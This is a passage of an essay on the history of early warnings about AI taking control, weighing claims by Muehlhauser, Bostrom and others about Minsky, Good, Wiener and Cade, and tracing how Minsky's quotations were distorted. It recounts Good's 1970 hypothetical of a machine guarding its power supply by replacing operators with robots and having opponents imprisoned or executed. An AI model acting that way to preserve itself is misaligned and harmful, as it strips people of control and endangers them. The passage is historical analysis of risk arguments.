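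Parts of the argument in *Life* were not new in 1970 either. In 1966 a writer named Cade, whom Muehlhauser quotes, argued that any nation that built a superhuman computer would want to use it for major policy decisions. Restricting the computer's information would make it less useful, but leaving it unrestricted would in effect surrender control. Rivals would then have to choose between "mechanical ministers" of their own and domination by countries that already had them. Darrach described the same competitive pressure four years later, but Cade explained it more fully, including why limits on the computer would be hard to keep up.

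What the timeline lacks is Minsky's reply about switching the machine off. It credits the discussion of that problem to Good, who in 1970 imagined an ultraintelligent machine protecting its power supply in stages:

1. It recommends its own operators, suggests good pay for them, and picks older men who wouldn't worry about losing their jobs.
2. It replaces the operators with robots.
3. It has its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks", and if necessary imprisoned or executed.

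Good concluded that people should watch the machine's "motivation", as they should with politicians. His machine has to be cunning and has to want to stay on, whereas Minsky's computer in *Life* needs neither quality, because people leave it on for fear of what would happen without it. The two replies differ enough that a history of the subject should include both, and a cautious writer could print Minsky's as "attributed to Minsky in *Life*". Muehlhauser called his timeline incomplete, so the omission of Minsky's reply may be an oversight.

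A reader who sees only a list of early warnings may think that the leading thinkers of the period agreed about the danger. One reader of Muehlhauser's timeline complained that he was creating a "cherry picked set" by leaving out the many people who were sceptical. Muehlhauser asked him for examples from before 1993, where the timeline ends, and later quoted one himself in his 2016 study. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and at least as eminent as Minsky at the time, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a bridge a long way off, "if we ever have to cross it at all".

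Muehlhauser had a better purpose for his list, one that hardly depends on whether Minsky was eminent. When another reader doubted that the history was worth his time, Muehlhauser replied that it could reduce "unwarranted hero worship" and help people judge how often others reach the same ideas independently.

Other writers rely on Minsky's eminence. Longterm Wiki, in its summary of a Muehlhauser post about Minsky's views on AI risk, says that his status as a pioneer "lends credibility" to the early concerns and counters the idea that they are recent or fringe. His remarks do show that the concern is not recent. But if his status makes the warning more credible, it should also make his forecast that few compartments of intellect would remain beyond machines by the 1990s more credible, and nobody now argues that it does. Minsky was an expert on what the programs of his day could do, but neither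 he nor anyone else had experience of what happens when a society depends on machines cleverer than itself.

### Did the pioneers neglect the danger?

Bostrom, who taught philosophy at Oxford, argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the pioneers of AI had given its risks no serious thought. He defined "superintelligence" as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance "in virtually all domains of interest". *Superintelligence Reading Group*, an online discussion of the book, quotes this definition for newcomers. Minsky's "intellectually superior beings" of 1966 are much the same thing. So at least one pioneer had thought about the kind of intellect Bostrom feared, though not necessarily about its risks.

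Whether the charge is fair depends on who counts as a pioneer. It is wrong if Turing and Good do, because Turing expected machines to take control and Good wrote in 1959 about giving them suitable aims. Norbert Wiener, an MIT mathematician who had founded the study of control and communication in animals and machines, warned in *Science* in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for people to interfere, so they should be quite sure that the purpose they put into it was the one they wanted. Arthur Samuel answered Wiener in the letter to *Science* that Minsky disputed in a 1961 footnote. Minsky therefore very probably knew that a colleague at MIT had raised the danger in print, but he chose to argue with Samuel about who deserves the credit for a clever program.

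A defender of Bostrom could say that these men were mathematicians who commented on AI, and that his charge is against the people who built the first programs. The charge fits the builders much better. The MIT laboratory's plans ranged from grammar to instant coffee but did not cover how to keep control of a powerful program. If Good could see in 1970 that the subject needed an association to discuss it, and hope for a thorough discussion by 1980, researchers at the laboratories could have seen that need too.

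Even so, Bostrom's charge is too sweeping. McCarthy may have been wrong in 1974 to think that sensible design would deal with most of the danger, but considering a danger and judging it small counts as serious thought. Fredkin was openly worried, and by his account some of his colleagues privately agreed. It would be fairer to say that early AI researchers did almost no work on the danger and published very little about it, though several of them knew of it.

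Bostrom's book also contains a version of the Riemann example, which he may have taken from Minsky. But nobody can date Minsky's remark, so it is not evidence against the claim that pioneers in the field's early decades never thought about machines taking control.

The example often appears without his name. In *Artificial Intelligence as an existential threat*, a 2014 discussion on the website MetaFilter, a commenter posted a passage that puts it beside the better-known paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Readers who meet the example this way would assume that it came from recent writers on AI risk, which makes the claim of neglect a little easier to believe.

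### Three guesses about the silence

In 2020 a user of the website LessWrong asked why nobody had written a book like *Superintelligence* in the 1950s. The post, *Did AI pioneers not worry much about AI risks?*, offered three possible reasons: the pioneers had published a lot about the risks that the questioner hadn't read, they privately knew that powerful AI was far off, or the risks are so counter-intuitive that people needed another 60 years to understand them.

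The record at MIT shows that the pioneers did not publish much about machines taking control. It also counts against the idea that people needed 60 more years to recognize the danger, because Good stated the main point in a few sentences in 1959, and Wiener's argument can be explained to a child with the story of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. Understanding the danger in detail has taken much longer, but people could have started earlier.

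The most believable of the three explanations is that the pioneers privately expected such machines to be a long way off. It doesn't fully explain Minsky, who put little effort into the question even when he thought they might be near.

One commenter replied to the question that they remembered Turing, Good, Minsky and Wiener all discussing AI risks. The commenter gave no quotations and wasn't sure how deeply any of them had explored the subject. Listing the four together hides large differences. Good returned to the subject for more than twenty years and proposed ways to deal with the risks, while Minsky had published half a sentence on control by 1970.

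Another user, Dagon, suggested that the share of AI writing devoted to risk was about the same then as now, and that there is a thousand times more writing today. This could explain a shortage of early papers on risk without reference to the pioneers' characters. If one publication in 500 concerned risk, a field with only 500 publications should have about one, and there would be about a 37% chance of finding none. But Dagon gave no figures for either period. The explanation also works less well for people who said that machines would surpass us within their own lifetimes, because they had a stronger reason than most to write about what would happen next.

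### How the wording changes

Quotations from Minsky have become shorter, and sometimes stranger, as people have copied them. The table includes works already discussed and Quotewise, a quotation website.

| Where it appears | Wording in the original | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| American Heritage | "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets" (*Life*, 1970) | Within ten years computers "won't even keep us as pets" (attributed to 1967) |
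| Quotewise | The forecast, the pets line and the Pentagon warning stand pages apart in *Life* | A single speech, joined by ellipses |
| Boys Who Cried AI | "Once the computers got control" follows advice to solve the control problem first | The sentence alone |
| Muehlhauser | The machine "will begin to educate itself" | The machine "will be able to educate itself" |
| *The Mind of the Machine* | People may not always compete "in wit or wisdom" | "in wit and wisdom" |

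The last two changes are copying errors by careful writers and hardly affect the meaning. The American Heritage version is much worse because it turns a remark about what might happen into a definite prediction for 1977.

*American Heritage* gave no source, so Minsky may have made a separate remark that the writer reported correctly. But the 1977 deadline falls within the range of 1973 to 1978 that *Life* gave for the first machine with average human intelligence. Somebody may have remembered the pets line and the short timetable from the *Life* article, combined them, and attached them to the 1967 forecast. If so, Minsky never said the sentence that is *American Heritage*'s best evidence of his cockiness, and part of it came from a forecast he denied making.

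Quotewise keeps Minsky's words unchanged but misleads by leaving text out. It goes straight from a machine with "incalculable" powers to "Once the computers got control, we might never get it back." A reader would naturally assume that the machine uses those powers to take control within about a year of its appearance. In *Life*, the several pages between the two sentences describe people handing over the economy, the army and diplomacy little by little. The ellipsis turns a gradual loss of control that people bring on themselves into a sudden seizure by a machine. It also ties the warning to the timetable, so when 1978 passed peacefully, the warning seemed to have failed too.

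Boys Who Cried AI, a site that collects mistaken predictions, prints the sentence about control among its quotations from Minsky. The sentence has not been shown wrong, though readers may assume from its placement that it has. Minsky was describing what might happen after computers got control, so the sentence can be shown wrong only if computers get control and people then take it back.

The web feature *This week in The History of AI* conveys the point of the pets line better than the pages that quote more of *Life*, because it explains that the remark was a warning against letting intelligent computers control vital systems. However, it contains careless errors elsewhere, such as calling the robot "Shakey the Dog", and it doesn't mention that Minsky denied the forecast in its headline.
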